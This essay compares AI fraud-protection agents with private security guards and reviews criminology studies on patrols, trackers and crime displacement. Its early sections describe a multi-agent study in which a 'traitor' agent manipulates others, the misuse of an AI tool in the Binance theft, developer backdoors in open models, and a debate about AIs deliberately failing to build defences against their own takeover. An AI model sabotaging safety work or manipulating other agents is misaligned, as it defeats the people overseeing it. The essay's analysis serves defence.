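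The researchers then added a guardian agent with no special training, which read the messages between the other agents and stopped everything if it detected a traitor. The attack success rate fell with all four models they tried, by 27 per cent for GPT-4.1, 30 per cent for Command-R, 55 per cent for Llama and 63 per cent for Mistral. These are relative reductions, so if the GPT-4.1 figure applies to the original attack success rate of 76 per cent, about 55 per cent of attacks would still have succeeded. With no traitor present, an AI judge rated the quality of the agents' plans at 3.67 out of 5 with the guardian and 3.56 without it, so the guardian doesn't seem to have interrupted much honest work.

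It was least effective when agents debated the answer to a question. Attacks in the debate fell by only 10 to 33 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for Mistral in the travel service. The traitor only had to spread falsehoods or distrust, and the agents had no tools that might have exposed it. This suggests that manipulation may be harder to guard against than unauthorised payments.

These models are now well behind the best available, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern. More capable models were often easier to manipulate, but the traitor always ran on the same model as its victims. A more capable model therefore also meant a more capable attacker, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Nöther and colleagues found that cruder attacks, which inserted hostile instructions into the user's request or a tool's output, were usually less effective than the traitor.

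In October 2026, attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help steal about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance detected the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they offered another engineer a job at a company that didn't exist and persuaded him to download a coding test containing malware. On 20 October, they used that engineer's computer and the AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they started emptying the wallets with stolen credentials.

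The attackers therefore used the AI tool to extend their access, several months after the first breach. Nothing suggests that the tool was a protective agent. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post that none of the other steps in the attack needed an AI model, and that the new element was that the victim had AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). A private protective agent would have the same weakness to a greater degree.

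Binance already had several layers of protection. Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* that the company had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts that year, but that its security software missed the malware in the coding test. (The FBI blames North Korea for the theft, which North Korea denies.) Binance also lost time during the theft because it had to invent procedures for cutting off access. A household with an agent would need a similar procedure, such as a number it could call, without going through the agent, to freeze the agent's access to the bank. Binance responded to the theft, which involved the misuse of an AI tool, partly by expanding its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour.

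Buterin prefers to assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and to limit the damage that follows. His sandbox and approval rules still apply if somebody takes over the AI, provided they run in separate software the AI can't change. He thinks monitoring for malicious behaviour is useful but often too slow, so he would add delays for the most important actions. These restrictions make an agent less convenient. A limit of $100 a day, for example, prevents sudden large losses but also stops the agent from paying an urgent hospital bill while its owner is asleep.

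### Loyalty and flattery

An agent can work as its supplier intended and still serve someone other than its user. Branwen argues that the companies behind today's chatbots have strong incentives to sell advertising and subscriptions and eventually to replace their users' labour. He would have the supplier charge users directly and give its founders enough votes to resist investors, and he would forbid it to steer users' views. This removes some bad incentives, but a subscription company still profits when its customers are afraid to cancel. Founder control also protects users only as long as the founders keep their word.

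Running a model at home doesn't guarantee that it is loyal to its user either. Its developer could have trained it to act in the developer's interest when it meets a certain trigger, and Buterin lists such backdoors among his concerns. Most "open" models come with their weights but without the training data and code that might help someone find a backdoor. In the longer term, Buterin hopes that many groups with different values will maintain open scam-detection models, so that users can choose among them. Besides helping with loyalty, this variety would be useful because agents from different sources might make different mistakes.

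Flattery is a subtler risk, especially for an agent meant to resemble its principal. A widow might fall in love with a man she met online and want to send him her savings. Everything she has written lately suggests that she trusts him, so an agent that has learned her current preferences would approve the payment. An agent that pleased her would also get better ratings than one that questioned the romance. Branwen says a guardian angel should help its principal develop their ideals, so he doesn't want it to follow every impulse. But he also wants the principal to be free from pressure they didn't choose, and the widow would probably see an argument with her agent as that kind of pressure.

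Forethought's partial answer is to judge the agent by what its user thinks weeks later instead of how they feel at the time. This works for a regretted email but less well for the widow, who may not learn the truth until her savings are gone. Alerting a trusted person seems more promising in her case, particularly if she chose that person before she met the man. Forethought also warns about "fallen angels", related tools that constrain or manipulate people instead of informing them. A nervous family could easily turn an alert system into such a tool.

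The same agent could isolate someone without lying. If it screens every message, it decides which people and arguments reach its user, who may never learn that a message was blocked. An agent that blocked the widow's worried sister for being upsetting might seem to be doing a good job. As a simple precaution, the agent could keep everything it blocks and show its user a random sample each week. Senders also need a way to appeal, and it would still be unclear who is liable for a wrongly blocked emergency call.

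### Sabotaged defences

All these precautions assume that someone can build a loyal agent. Kokotajlo pointed out that in the worse ending of *AI 2027*, nobody learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone until it is too late. The researcher Abram Demski added that AIs would develop the defensive technology, and that the most capable of them would be working together. If a defence could stop them from taking over, they could fail to invent it or produce a version that didn't work.

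Tom Davidson replied that this would be risky for the AIs, because people might notice. He suggested asking an AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and asking human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, its developers would have some evidence of sabotage and could train against it. Kokotajlo doubted that the evidence would be clear. Experts disagree about which projects are most promising, so an AI could put a lot of visible effort into other defences and neglect the few that mattered. He compared this with OpenAI. In his view, the company does little to prevent a concentration of power, but people disagree about whether that is sinister or just a difference in priorities.

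Davidson conceded that a company in a race probably wouldn't make the effort, and that the effort might not help much even if it did. Kokotajlo conceded that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted the defences built. The comparison with experts works best while human experts are still good enough to spot what is missing, which is a reason to build protective agents early.

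They also disagreed about timing. Kokotajlo feared that aligned AIs six months behind a hostile one would lose, whereas Davidson thought six months might not matter much if a takeover required years of building physical infrastructure. For an agent that guards a bank account, a much shorter delay would probably matter, since stealing money doesn't require building infrastructure. Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned whether defences arrive in time for more immediate problems, asking why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before it appeared.

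### How much a second layer adds

If one safeguard misses 10 per cent of attacks, it is tempting to add another that also misses 10 per cent and expect only 1 per cent to get past both. This is correct only if the two fail independently. In general, the share of attacks that both miss is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each safeguard misses and r is the correlation between their failures. The first part is the answer for independent safeguards. The second part is the covariance, which measures how much more often they fail together than chance would predict. With both miss rates at 10 per cent and a correlation of 0.5, the calculation is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. So 5.5 per cent of attacks get past both, more than five times as many as with independent safeguards. At a correlation of 1, the second safeguard adds nothing and all of the original 10 per cent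 get through.

An independent check that missed half of all attacks would bring the total miss rate down to 5 per cent, slightly better than adding the excellent but correlated safeguard. For the old man, that check might be a simple rule that holds any large payment to a new account for 24 hours. The rule doesn't depend on who the caller sounds like, so a cloned voice good enough to fool his agent wouldn't affect it.

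Persistent attackers make the difference larger. Suppose a fraud ring tries 50 unrelated tricks on the same household. If each trick has a 1 per cent chance of getting past both safeguards, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39 per cent. If each has a 5.5 per cent chance, that rises to about 94 per cent. Real attackers can do better by buying the same products, finding a trick that beats both and using it on thousands of customers.

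The one advantage of correlated safeguards is fewer false alarms in total. If two safeguards each wrongly stop 5 per cent of honest messages, and either can block a message, independent ones will together stop 9.75 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, they will stop about 7.4 per cent because their errors often fall on the same messages. A household that adds very different safeguards will therefore be interrupted more often than one that adds similar ones.

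Safeguards built on different models may still fail together because, as Demski argued, even hundreds of AI companies would be using similar methods and data. Nöther and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They published success rates for 17 categories of harm and found the pattern largely consistent across models. Based on those rates, the correlation across categories between Llama's larger model and GPT-4.1 is about 0.8, although different companies made them. But the correlation between GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, a model trained to reason step by step, is close to zero. Both figures are rough because some categories appear to contain only one or two test actions.

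They also can't be used directly as values of r in the formula, because two models can be weak in the same category and still fall for different attacks within it. To measure r, researchers would have to run both models against the same attacks and record each failure. Such a test would be particularly useful for Buterin's proposal to require approval from both a human and an AI for risky actions. He hopes that people and language models fail in different ways, since people get distracted and models are vulnerable to text designed to fool them. That seems likely for instructions hidden in a web page, but a convincing imitation of a man's daughter might fool both him and the model, especially if the model has spent years learning to think like him.

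## Whether private guards add protection

Researchers can estimate what private guards add to the police by comparing crime counts in places that have both with counts in similar places that have only the police. They don't need to know how often a guard and a police officer miss the same burglar.

Guarded and unguarded places are hard to compare because people tend to hire guards where crime is high or rising. Guarded streets can therefore look more dangerous than unguarded ones even when the guards help. The better studies avoid this problem by comparing the two sides of a patrol boundary, following an area before and after patrols begin, or randomly assigning extra guards to some places.

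### University police

The University of Pennsylvania has its own police force in Philadelphia. *Police, Crime and the Usefulness of Economics* (2012), an economist's post on the blog Marginal Revolution, puts the force at about 100 officers, who patrol the campus and much of the surrounding neighbourhood. City police patrol the same streets. The university's officers can make arrests, so they are private police rather than ordinary guards.

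*The Effect of Private Police on Crime* (MacDonald, Klick and Grunwald, 2012) compared blocks just inside the university's patrol boundary with blocks just outside it. Nothing on the street marks the boundary, so housing and residents should change gradually across it, while the number of officers changes suddenly. If crime also changes suddenly there, the extra officers are the likely cause. Economists call this method a geographic regression discontinuity design.

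In their 2012 draft, MacDonald and colleagues estimated that the extra police meant 45 to 60 per cent fewer crimes. In the published version, *The Effect of Private Police on Crime*, the range is 43 to 73 per cent. According to CEBCP's *Neighborhood*, a summary from a research centre on crime policy, the published range covers several categories of crime between 2005 and 2010. It therefore spans separate estimates rather than showing the margin of error around one, and the higher top figure doesn't mean that the force had become more effective. Neither abstract gives a reason for the change.

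These reductions are large, but so was the increase in policing. Offsetting Behaviour's *police benefits* (2015), a blog post that quotes the study, puts the increase at about 200 per cent, or three times the usual police presence. According to Marginal Revolution's summary of earlier research, 10 per cent more public police typically reduces property crime by 3 to 4 per cent and violent crime by 4 to 5 per cent. If each further 10 per cent increase in police cuts the remaining crime by the same percentage, tripling the police would cut property crime by about 32 per cent and violent crime by about 41 per cent. If the effect instead grows in direct proportion to the number of police added, the cuts would be about 70 and 96 per cent. The Philadelphia results fall between these predictions, so the university's officers seem to deter crime roughly as well as city police do.

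The study's main weakness is that it compares places over a single period. It can't show whether the blocks inside the boundary were safer before the university started patrolling them, and some of the difference in crime could be due to crime moving across the boundary.

The University of Chicago has a similar force, whose officers have full police powers under Illinois law and do part of their training at the city's police academy. The university extended their patrols to 52 additional populated blocks in October 2001 and to another 77 in April 2004. Heaton, Hunt and colleagues (2016), in *The Short- and Long-Run Effects of Private Law Enforcement*, compared monthly crime on those blocks with crime on 1,953 nearby blocks that only the city police patrolled. They found no measurable change after either expansion. Their best estimate was a fall of about 1 per cent, and its standard error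 implies a 95 per cent range from a 15 per cent fall to a 15 per cent rise. An immediate effect as large as the one in Philadelphia is therefore very unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

Heaton and colleagues then compared the two sides of the patrol boundary, using all crimes from April 2004 to May 2012. They found 63 per cent more violent crime just outside it, but no clear difference in property crime. They concluded that the extra police reduced violent crime by more than half in the long run. Their result implies a substantial reduction, but one of less than half, because 63 per cent more crime outside the boundary means 39 per cent less inside it. The 63 per cent also appears to be a coefficient on a logarithmic scale, which would convert to 88 per cent more crime outside and 47 per cent less inside.

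The "later fall" in Chicago is an inference from these two results, because nobody observed violent crime falling by anything like that amount. In the newly patrolled areas, crime began to fall only about 80 months after the officers arrived, and the decline was small enough to be chance. The boundary comparison begins in the same month as the second expansion, so along that stretch of the boundary, most of its eight years are from the period when the before-and-after comparison found no effect. Some of the gap may also be older than the patrols. Rents and poverty rates differed across the boundary too, although most other resident characteristics did not.

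Heaton and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that offenders adjust slowly. When police suddenly flood an area after a terrorist attack, crime there tends to fall at once, perhaps because thieves can go a few weeks without stealing. They can't wait out a permanent patrol, and finding another income may take them years. The researchers also considered whether the city police had moved officers elsewhere or residents had become less careful. They thought both unlikely, but had no data on residents' precautions.

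### Guards who can only watch

In September 2013, the victim of an armed robbery in Lower Rockridge, a neighbourhood of Oakland, California, began crowdfunding private patrols. From November, one or two unarmed guards at a time patrolled about 0.4 square miles by car or on foot. Their job was to be visible, watch for trouble and call the police. The police normally had one patrol unit for an area of that size, so the guards were a considerable addition.

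Fabbri and Klick (2021), in *The ineffectiveness of ‘observe and report’ patrols on crime*, found that crime fell at first but that the effect was gone within six months. That result comes from their main comparison, which used a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other Oakland police beats with a similar crime record before the patrols. A simpler comparison with the rest of the city shows 21 fewer crimes a month over the first six months, in an area that averaged 89 a month.

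Fabbri and Klick suggest that the uniforms worried offenders until the offenders learned that the guards could do no more than any resident with a phone, but they have no direct evidence of what offenders believed. A footnote in their draft points to another possible explanation. The guards patrolled for 12 hours each weekday until March 2014, when their hours dropped to four, at about the time the effect faded. The shorter hours probably don't fully explain why the effect faded, because they rose to eight in April and stayed there, and the effect did not come back.

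The fading was also less steady than the summary suggests. In the simpler comparison, total crime was still 16 to 18 crimes a month below expectation in the second half of the first year. It rose to 48 above expectation about a year and a half after the patrols began, then was about 20 below again at two years. That pattern doesn't fit offenders gradually learning that the guards were harmless. Fabbri and Klick have good reason to distrust these figures, since crime in the neighbourhood was following a different path from the rest of the city even before the patrols. But their synthetic control estimates are imprecise too. Only the first three months show a statistically significant fall, and only at the lenient 10 per cent level.

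Guards without police powers may have done a little better at English railway stations. *‘Lowering the threshold of effective deterrence’* (Ariel, Bland and Sutherland, 2017) reports a randomised trial at 41 stations on the South West Trains network. At 21 of them, the researchers asked the company's guards to visit places with a record of crime, such as platforms and cycle sheds, as often as possible and for 15 minutes at a time. The other 20 stations kept their usual service. The guards were unarmed and couldn't arrest or detain anyone. Their handheld trackers recorded 2,834 visits at the chosen stations and 1,415 at the others.

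Ariel and colleagues report a 16 per cent fall in crimes reported by victims and witnesses, but their adjusted averages for whole stations are 36.33 crimes with the extra patrols and 40.09 without them, a difference of 9 per cent. The p-value is 0.066, so a difference at least that large would occur about one time in 15 if the patrols had no effect. This p-value is probably too low, because the statistical model allows for less variation between stations than there was.

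It is also odd that crime hardly differed at the spots the guards were visiting but was about 21 per cent lower in the rest of the station. Ariel and colleagues think that offenders couldn't tell where the guarded area ended, so they treated the whole station as risky. That could explain a fall everywhere, but not why the guarded spots saw almost none of it. Chance may have played a part. The year before, the stations chosen for extra patrols had nearly twice as many victim-reported crimes as the others, so the result depends heavily on the statistical adjustment.

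The extra patrols totalled 82 hours, or less than four hours per station over about six months. It would be surprising if so little patrolling reduced crime by nearly a tenth. If it did, the reduction was cheap, since Ariel and colleagues put the cost of the patrols at $820. The guards also seem to have helped the police find offences. At the targeted spots, police detected about two crimes per station with the extra patrols, compared with about one without them.

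The trial doesn't contradict the Oakland study, because it ended at about the point when Oakland's patrols stopped working. It also couldn't show whether a sustained increase would keep its effect, because by August and September the chosen stations were getting slightly less patrol time than the others.

There is little older research on ordinary guards. Ariel and colleagues cite a systematic review that found only three before-and-after studies, all in car parks. Two showed less vehicle theft, and the third, in Rotterdam, showed no significant effect. Crime generally falls in business improvement districts, where local businesses or residents pay extra taxes for local services, but Fabbri and Klick point out that these districts buy street cleaning and cameras as well as guards.

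The most direct comparison between guards and private police comes from American campuses. In *Private Security and Deterrence*, Klick and MacDonald (2023) found that private campus police deter crime about as well as public police, but they found no evidence that guards hired by colleges do the same. This supports the Oakland result, but much of the evidence that police powers matter comes from the same small group of researchers. Klick worked on the Philadelphia and Oakland studies, and MacDonald worked on those in Philadelphia and Chicago.

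### Supervision in New Orleans

The French Quarter Task Force was a privately run patrol staffed by off-duty New Orleans police officers. Sidney Torres, a local businessman who had made his money in sanitation, started it in 2015 and put in $380,000. According to The Week's *New Orleans has created an Uber-like police force for the French Quarter*, people reported trouble through a phone app, which alerted the nearest officer, who drove over in a small off-road vehicle.

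Cheng and Long (2018), in *Improving police services*, estimated that the patrols in New Orleans's French Quarter reduced robberies by 37.4 per cent, aggravated assaults by 16.9 per cent and thefts by 13 per cent. According to Hadah (2025), in *Effect of Police on Crime*, a lecture at Tulane University, Cheng and Long compared the French Quarter with 70 other neighbourhoods before and after the patrols began. As a check, they looked at homicide, which they didn't expect the patrols to affect. The comparison assumes that crime in the French Quarter would otherwise have followed the same trend as in the other neighbourhoods, which is hard to be sure of for a small tourist district. Hadah also doubts how far the results apply elsewhere.

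The task force later moved from private to public management, and Hadah reports that it worked better when privately managed. Cheng and Long used the change to study supervision, and they estimate that closer monitoring and performance incentives led the patrols to prevent about 22 robberies and five to six aggravated assaults each quarter. This is the best evidence that supervision matters, because the patrols used police officers in both periods.

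But the private period came first. If offenders gradually got used to the patrols, the effect would have weakened under public management no matter how well the new managers supervised their officers. The handover could also have changed other things, such as the patrols' hours and routes.

The patrols eventually ran out of money. French Quarter voters refused in December 2020 to renew a sales tax for extra public safety, according to BGR, a New Orleans research group. Two months later, The Lens' *French Quarter security patrols run out of money* (2021) reported that the mayor's office and the district that ran the patrols were blaming each other. Short-lived funding would be a serious problem if Heaton and colleagues are right that private police need many years to have their full effect.

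### Armed guards at sea

Merchant ships off Somalia hired armed guards who had no police powers. *Vessel protection against piracy in the Gulf of Guinea*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, notes that pirates never hijacked a ship with armed guards in the western Indian Ocean. If a guard's only task is to keep attackers off one ship, being able to shoot may be more useful than being able to arrest them.

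Several countries sent navies to the same waters, and the guards and navies probably helped each other. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that navies could spend more time hunting for pirates because guards were defending the ships. The navies presumably helped the guards too, because a navy can capture the pirates' boat, while pirates driven off by a guard can try again the next day.

The record of guarded ships can't separate these effects, and it overstates the protection guards add to the extent that pirates chose other targets instead. Do, Ma and Ruiz Ortega approached this problem in a World Bank working paper by modeling how pirates respond to navies and private guards, using data on attacks, hijackings and ransoms.

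### Why the results differ

The five studies on land differ in more than the guards' powers.

| Place | Power to arrest | Extra presence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | Yes | About 200 per cent more police | 43 to 73 per cent less crime inside the boundary |
| Chicago | Yes | 50 to 100 per cent more police | No measurable change after patrols expanded, but 39 to 47 per cent less violent crime inside the boundary |
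| New Orleans | Yes | Off-duty police sent out through an app | Robberies down 37 per cent, aggravated assaults 17 per cent, thefts 13 per cent |
| Oakland | No | One or two guards for part of the day, alongside one police unit | An early fall that disappeared within six months |
| English stations | No | Less than four extra hours per station | About 9 per cent less crime, possibly by chance |

The number of guards alone does not explain these results. Oakland's residents added a lot of patrolling with no lasting effect, while the station guards added very little and may have had some effect. The size of the increase in Chicago is uncertain. Heaton and colleagues estimate it at about 50 per cent in 2010 and about 100 per cent in 2014, although the university's full-time officers fell from 145 to about 92 between those years.

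The power to act fits the results better, since all the large reductions came from people who could make arrests. But police officers also have more training, usually carry guns, and in the United States earned about $65,000 a year in 2017, compared with less than $31,000 for guards, according to Fabbri and Klick. None of these studies compared otherwise identical guards with and without arrest powers, so a poorly trained guard who could make arrests might do no better than the guards in Oakland. For the same reason, the successes in Philadelphia and New Orleans are weak evidence about ordinary guards.

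Supervision may explain some of the difference between police and guards, since it seems to have mattered even among trained officers in New Orleans. But recording what guards do isn't enough. The station guards carried trackers throughout the trial, and their extra visits still tailed off.

Offender learning is the hardest explanation to test. It is supposed to have weakened the effect of patrols in Oakland within months and strengthened it in Chicago over many years. Both could be true, because offenders in Oakland may have learned that the guards were harmless, while those in Chicago learned that the police were there to stay. Because learning could explain both a fading effect and a growing one, researchers need to ask offenders what they believed or measure those beliefs another way.

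Whether private guards are worth their cost depends on how much protection they add. Fabbri and Klick cite an estimate that an extra dollar spent on American police brings more than $1.60 in benefits. A guard who costs half as much as a police officer would be equally good value with half the effect. In Oakland, the guards' lasting effect seems to have been close to zero, so even cheap guards would have been poor value.

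### AI agents that detect but cannot act

An AI agent that only warns its user is the closest equivalent to a guard in Oakland, and Forethought's advisory angel would work this way most of the time. The agent has an important advantage because the user it warns can hang up immediately, whereas the Oakland guards had to call police who might arrive after the thief had gone.

How much that helps depends on how often the user acts on the warnings. If an agent detects 90 per cent of frauds and its user acts on 20 per cent of the warnings in time, it will stop 18 per cent of the frauds. Raising detection to 99 per cent would increase this to just under 20 per cent, but persuading the user to act on twice as many warnings would increase it to 36 per cent. Once an agent is good at detection, its designers may therefore stop more fraud by improving the response, for example by letting the agent hold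 a payment until the next morning. The elderly man's agent already had that power, so it was not purely an observer.

The percentages from the guard studies don't transfer to AI agents, because they mostly measure deterrence. A burglar can see a uniform and worry about arrest, but a fraudster on the phone usually can't tell whether an agent is listening, and may be in a country where arrest is unlikely. The agent then has to stop attempts one by one, unless enough people have agents that fraud becomes unprofitable.

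Offenders would probably learn an AI agent's limits more quickly. If offenders in Oakland did work out what the guards could do, it took them several months. Someone planning a fraud could buy the agent, find out in an evening that it only gives warnings, and write a script that tells victims to expect a warning and ignore it. Knowing about a compulsory delay would help a fraudster less, because the payment would still have to wait.

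The New Orleans findings suggest that somebody should also check whether agents keep working well after people install them. Software doesn't get tired, but users can turn off its warnings, and a supplier can save money by switching to a weaker model. The measure used to pay suppliers matters too, because a supplier paid per warning would have a reason to send too many, while one paid according to money saved would have a reason to care whether anyone acted on them.

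AI agents would make it much easier to test the question that the guard studies leave open, because a supplier can change one permission and leave everything else the same. Researchers could randomly assign households to an agent that only warns, the same agent with the power to delay payments, or no agent. They would need to count the legitimate payments that the agent delayed as well as the money lost to fraud. The trial should also run for at least two years, since a six-month trial in Oakland would have made the patrols look like a success.

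## How one person's protection changes another's risk

The guard studies mostly measured crime in the places where the guards worked. Whether protection also pushes crime elsewhere or reduces it there too depends partly on whether criminals can tell who is protected.

### Visible and hidden protection

A burglar can see barbed wire and deadbolts, so he can pick a house without them. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1997) pointed out that such precautions may shift crime to unprotected people. Precautions that criminals can't see may protect those people too, because any target might have them.

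A small model from Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, shows why. A thief steals a car if

B(1 − P) − JP ≥ C

where B is what he earns by delivering the car, P is his chance of failing, J is how bad jail would be for him, and C is the cost of the theft in time and equipment.

Suppose a stolen car earns a thief $1,000, jail is as bad for him as losing $10,000, and each attempt costs him $300. He fails and goes to jail 5 per cent of the time with an ordinary car and 30 per cent of the time with one that has a tracker. Before subtracting the $300, an ordinary car is worth $450 to him on average and a car with a tracker is worth minus $2,300, so he steals only ordinary cars. If 10 per cent of cars have trackers and stickers identify them, he steals from the other 90 per cent. Without the stickers, his chance of failing with any car is 7.5 per cent and its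 average value falls to $175, which is less than the $300 he would spend, so he stops stealing.

Hidden protection deters the thief only if it is common enough. In this example, he would carry on if fewer than about 5.5 per cent of cars had trackers. Being caught must also carry a penalty. If he faced no risk of jail, a random car would still be worth $925 to him and the trackers would not deter him.

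Visible protection can also reduce crime overall. Cook and MacDonald (2011), in *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime*, note that people usually guard the most valuable targets best. A thief who can only reach costume jewellery may decide that theft is no longer worthwhile. Amateurs may give up sooner than professionals, since they steal mainly when it is easy.

### The same car tracker in two countries

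LoJack is a radio transmitter the size of a deck of cards, hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. In the United States, the company allowed no visible sign that a car had one. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that police recovered 95 per cent of stolen cars with LoJack, compared with roughly 60 per cent of all stolen cars.

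LoJack needed the cooperation of local police, so it arrived in different cities at different times. It started in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994. Ayres and Levitt used these differences in timing to estimate its effect. According to *Lojack*, a set of teaching slides about the study, their data covered 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994 and included local economic conditions, police and the age of the population.

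After LoJack arrived, car theft fell by 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles and Long Beach. LoJack probably didn't cause all of the decline, because crime was also changing quickly for other reasons. Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three devices in a central city prevented one theft a year. At about $4,000 lost per theft, each device would save roughly $1,300 a year, which is close to the benefit to other people that Cook and MacDonald quote from the study. Other kinds of crime hardly changed, so car thieves don't seem to have switched to burglary or robbery.

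These are large effects for a device that only about 2 per cent of cars had five years after it was introduced in an area. They are probably so large because professional thieves steal many cars. If 3 per cent of cars have LoJack, a thief who steals 50 at random has a 78 per cent chance of taking at least one with a transmitter. That car can lead the police to a chop shop, an illegal workshop that takes stolen cars apart for parts. In Los Angeles alone, LoJack led to the break-up of 53 chop shops.

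The person who pays for LoJack gets little of this benefit. The device doesn't make their own car any less likely to be stolen than the car parked next to it, and theft insurance already covers most of the loss. Ayres and Levitt estimated that owners and their insurers receive less than 10 per cent of the total benefit. As a result, far fewer people buy LoJack than would be best for the city.

In Mexico, Ford fitted LoJack transmitters free to selected new models in four states, starting with one model in one state in 2001, and its dealers advertised which models had them. A thief could therefore recognise a protected car without finding the transmitter. Ford charged the same price nationwide, so drivers worried about theft had little reason to buy in one state rather than another.

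Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied insurers' theft reports from 1999 to 2004. Thieves might have moved to states without LoJack, so he couldn't treat those states as an unaffected comparison group. He looked instead for breaks in each group's own theft trend when LoJack arrived.

Thefts of the protected Fords fell by 48 per cent, from 247 a year to 128. In states without LoJack, thefts of the same models rose by 52 per cent, or about 22 a year, so about 18 per cent of the prevented thefts reappeared there. The rise was 156 per cent in those within 320 kilometres of a LoJack state. Gonzalez-Navarro thinks the reason is the trade in stolen parts, because a chop shop with customers for Ford parts can't supply them with parts from another make.

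The true displacement could be larger than 18 per cent. The conclusion of the 2008 draft was that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of the prevented ones. Some thefts could also have shifted to other models within the LoJack states, where thieves took nearly 3,900 insured cars of those models each year. If thieves had stolen one of these cars for each of the remaining 97 prevented thefts, the total would have risen by only 2.5 per cent, too little for the study to rule out. But in the published estimates, thefts of these models fell slightly, so the evidence is, on balance, against much hidden displacement.

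One detail from Mexico resembles the American result. After the first year, owners had to pay around $100 to keep the service, and only 60 per cent did. Thefts of these cars were 51 per cent lower in their first year on the road and still 44 per cent lower in their second. Thieves could recognise the model but not whether its owner had paid, so owners who stopped paying kept most of the benefit.

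### Banks, homes and business districts

Italian bank robbers moved to other targets more readily than Mexican car thieves. In *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement*, Maheshri and Mastrobuoni (2021) used ten years of records of robberies and guard hirings at Italian banks. They found that hiring a guard reduced a branch's chance of being robbed by 35 to 40 per cent, but that over half of the robberies averted there moved to nearby branches without guards. Robberies did not increase at nearby branches with guards. The guards stood outside in uniform, so robbers could see from the street which branches had them.

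This kind of displacement can push banks into hiring guards they would rather do without. An average Italian branch had a 7 per cent chance of an attempted robbery each year. Suppose a guard lowers that to 4.4 per cent, raises the risk at an unguarded branch next door by 1.4 points, and costs as much as 3 points of risk. Hiring a guard isn't worthwhile for a branch with no guards nearby, because it saves only 2.6 points, but it becomes worthwhile once the neighbour has a guard, because it then saves 4. Two branches could therefore end up spending the equivalent of 6 points in total to remove 5.2 points of risk.

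Maheshri and Mastrobuoni showed in their 2019 draft that a government tax on guards isn't always the right policy, because banks can also get stuck with too few guards. They suggested restricting guards in thinly populated areas and possibly requiring them in dense cities. If every branch in a city has a guard, a robber gains nothing by walking to the next one.

Better security at banks doesn't always push robbers elsewhere, though. When Australian banks improved their security, people feared that robbers would turn to softer targets such as pharmacies and petrol stations. In *Target Hardening of Banks in Australia and Displacement of Robberies*, Clarke, Field and McGrath (1991) examined robberies from 1979 to 1989 and found little evidence that bank robbers had even moved to other states.

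Since 1999, builders in the Netherlands have had to fit burglary-proof doors and windows to new homes, so residents get this protection without choosing it. *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?* (Vollaard and van Ours, 2011) used a national survey of crime victims to compare homes finished just before and just after the rule took effect. It found that the rule reduced the annual burglary risk from 1.1 to 0.8 per cent, a fall of 26 per cent. It found no evidence that burglars moved to older homes or to stealing bicycles and things from cars.

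The reason may be that burglars didn't avoid the new homes. They seem to have tried them almost as often as the older ones and failed more often. Before adjusting for other differences, 4.3 per cent of households in the older group reported a burglary or an attempt over two years, compared with 4.1 per cent in the newer group. The gap was much wider for completed burglaries, at 2.15 and 1.61 per cent. Builders also put up most Dutch homes in batches of 20 or more, so many neighbours had the same locks.

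Still, the finding of no displacement is somewhat uncertain. A working-paper version of *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?* called the effect on older homes ambiguous, and Maheshri and Mastrobuoni suggest that burglars may have moved too far away for the study to detect.

When everyone has to take the same precaution, offenders have fewer unprotected targets to switch to. Cook and MacDonald report that Germany required steering locks on all cars, old and new, in 1961, and thefts then fell sharply. When American manufacturers began marking the parts of new models that thieves favoured, thefts shifted towards older, unmarked cars.

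Business improvement districts in Los Angeles apply the same principle to a neighbourhood. If the owners approve a district, the city charges all of them, including those who voted against it, so no shop can benefit from its neighbours' guards without paying. Some districts spend heavily on security, including Hollywood's, which spent just over $1 million a year on armed guards who had retired from law enforcement.

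Cook and MacDonald compared crime before and after these districts began, using annual data on 1,072 small areas from 1994 to 2005. Serious crime fell by about 11 per cent and robbery by 18 per cent, with no detectable change in adjacent areas. Arrests fell by 32 per cent, so the districts weren't simply using more of the city's police and courts. An extra $10,000 of security spending in an area was associated with about 3.4 fewer crimes, and they valued the prevented robberies and assaults at roughly 20 times the cost. That ratio is uncertain because the districts also spend money on things other than guards.

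The Los Angeles result is closer to the norm than the Italian one. Cook and MacDonald cite a review of 102 evaluations of local crime prevention, which found spillover benefits about as often as displacement. Where displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the direct effect. But most offenders in those evaluations had to travel, learn a new area and risk arrest. A fraudster with a phone list only has to dial the next number, so AI fraud may move to new victims more easily than burglary does.

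### A worked example

Suppose an attacker makes 200 attempts a year on 1,000 unprotected users, never tries the same person twice and always succeeds. Each user then faces a 20 per cent risk.

Then 300 users buy protection that always works and that the attacker can see. He moves all his attempts to the other 700 and still has 200 victims, so the risk to each unprotected user rises to 200 ÷ 700, or 28.6 per cent.

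If the protection is hidden, the attacker has to choose from all 1,000 users at random. If the chance of choosing a protected user makes him cut his attempts to 140, each unprotected user faces a 14 per cent risk. About 42 of his attempts hit protected users and fail, leaving 98 victims.

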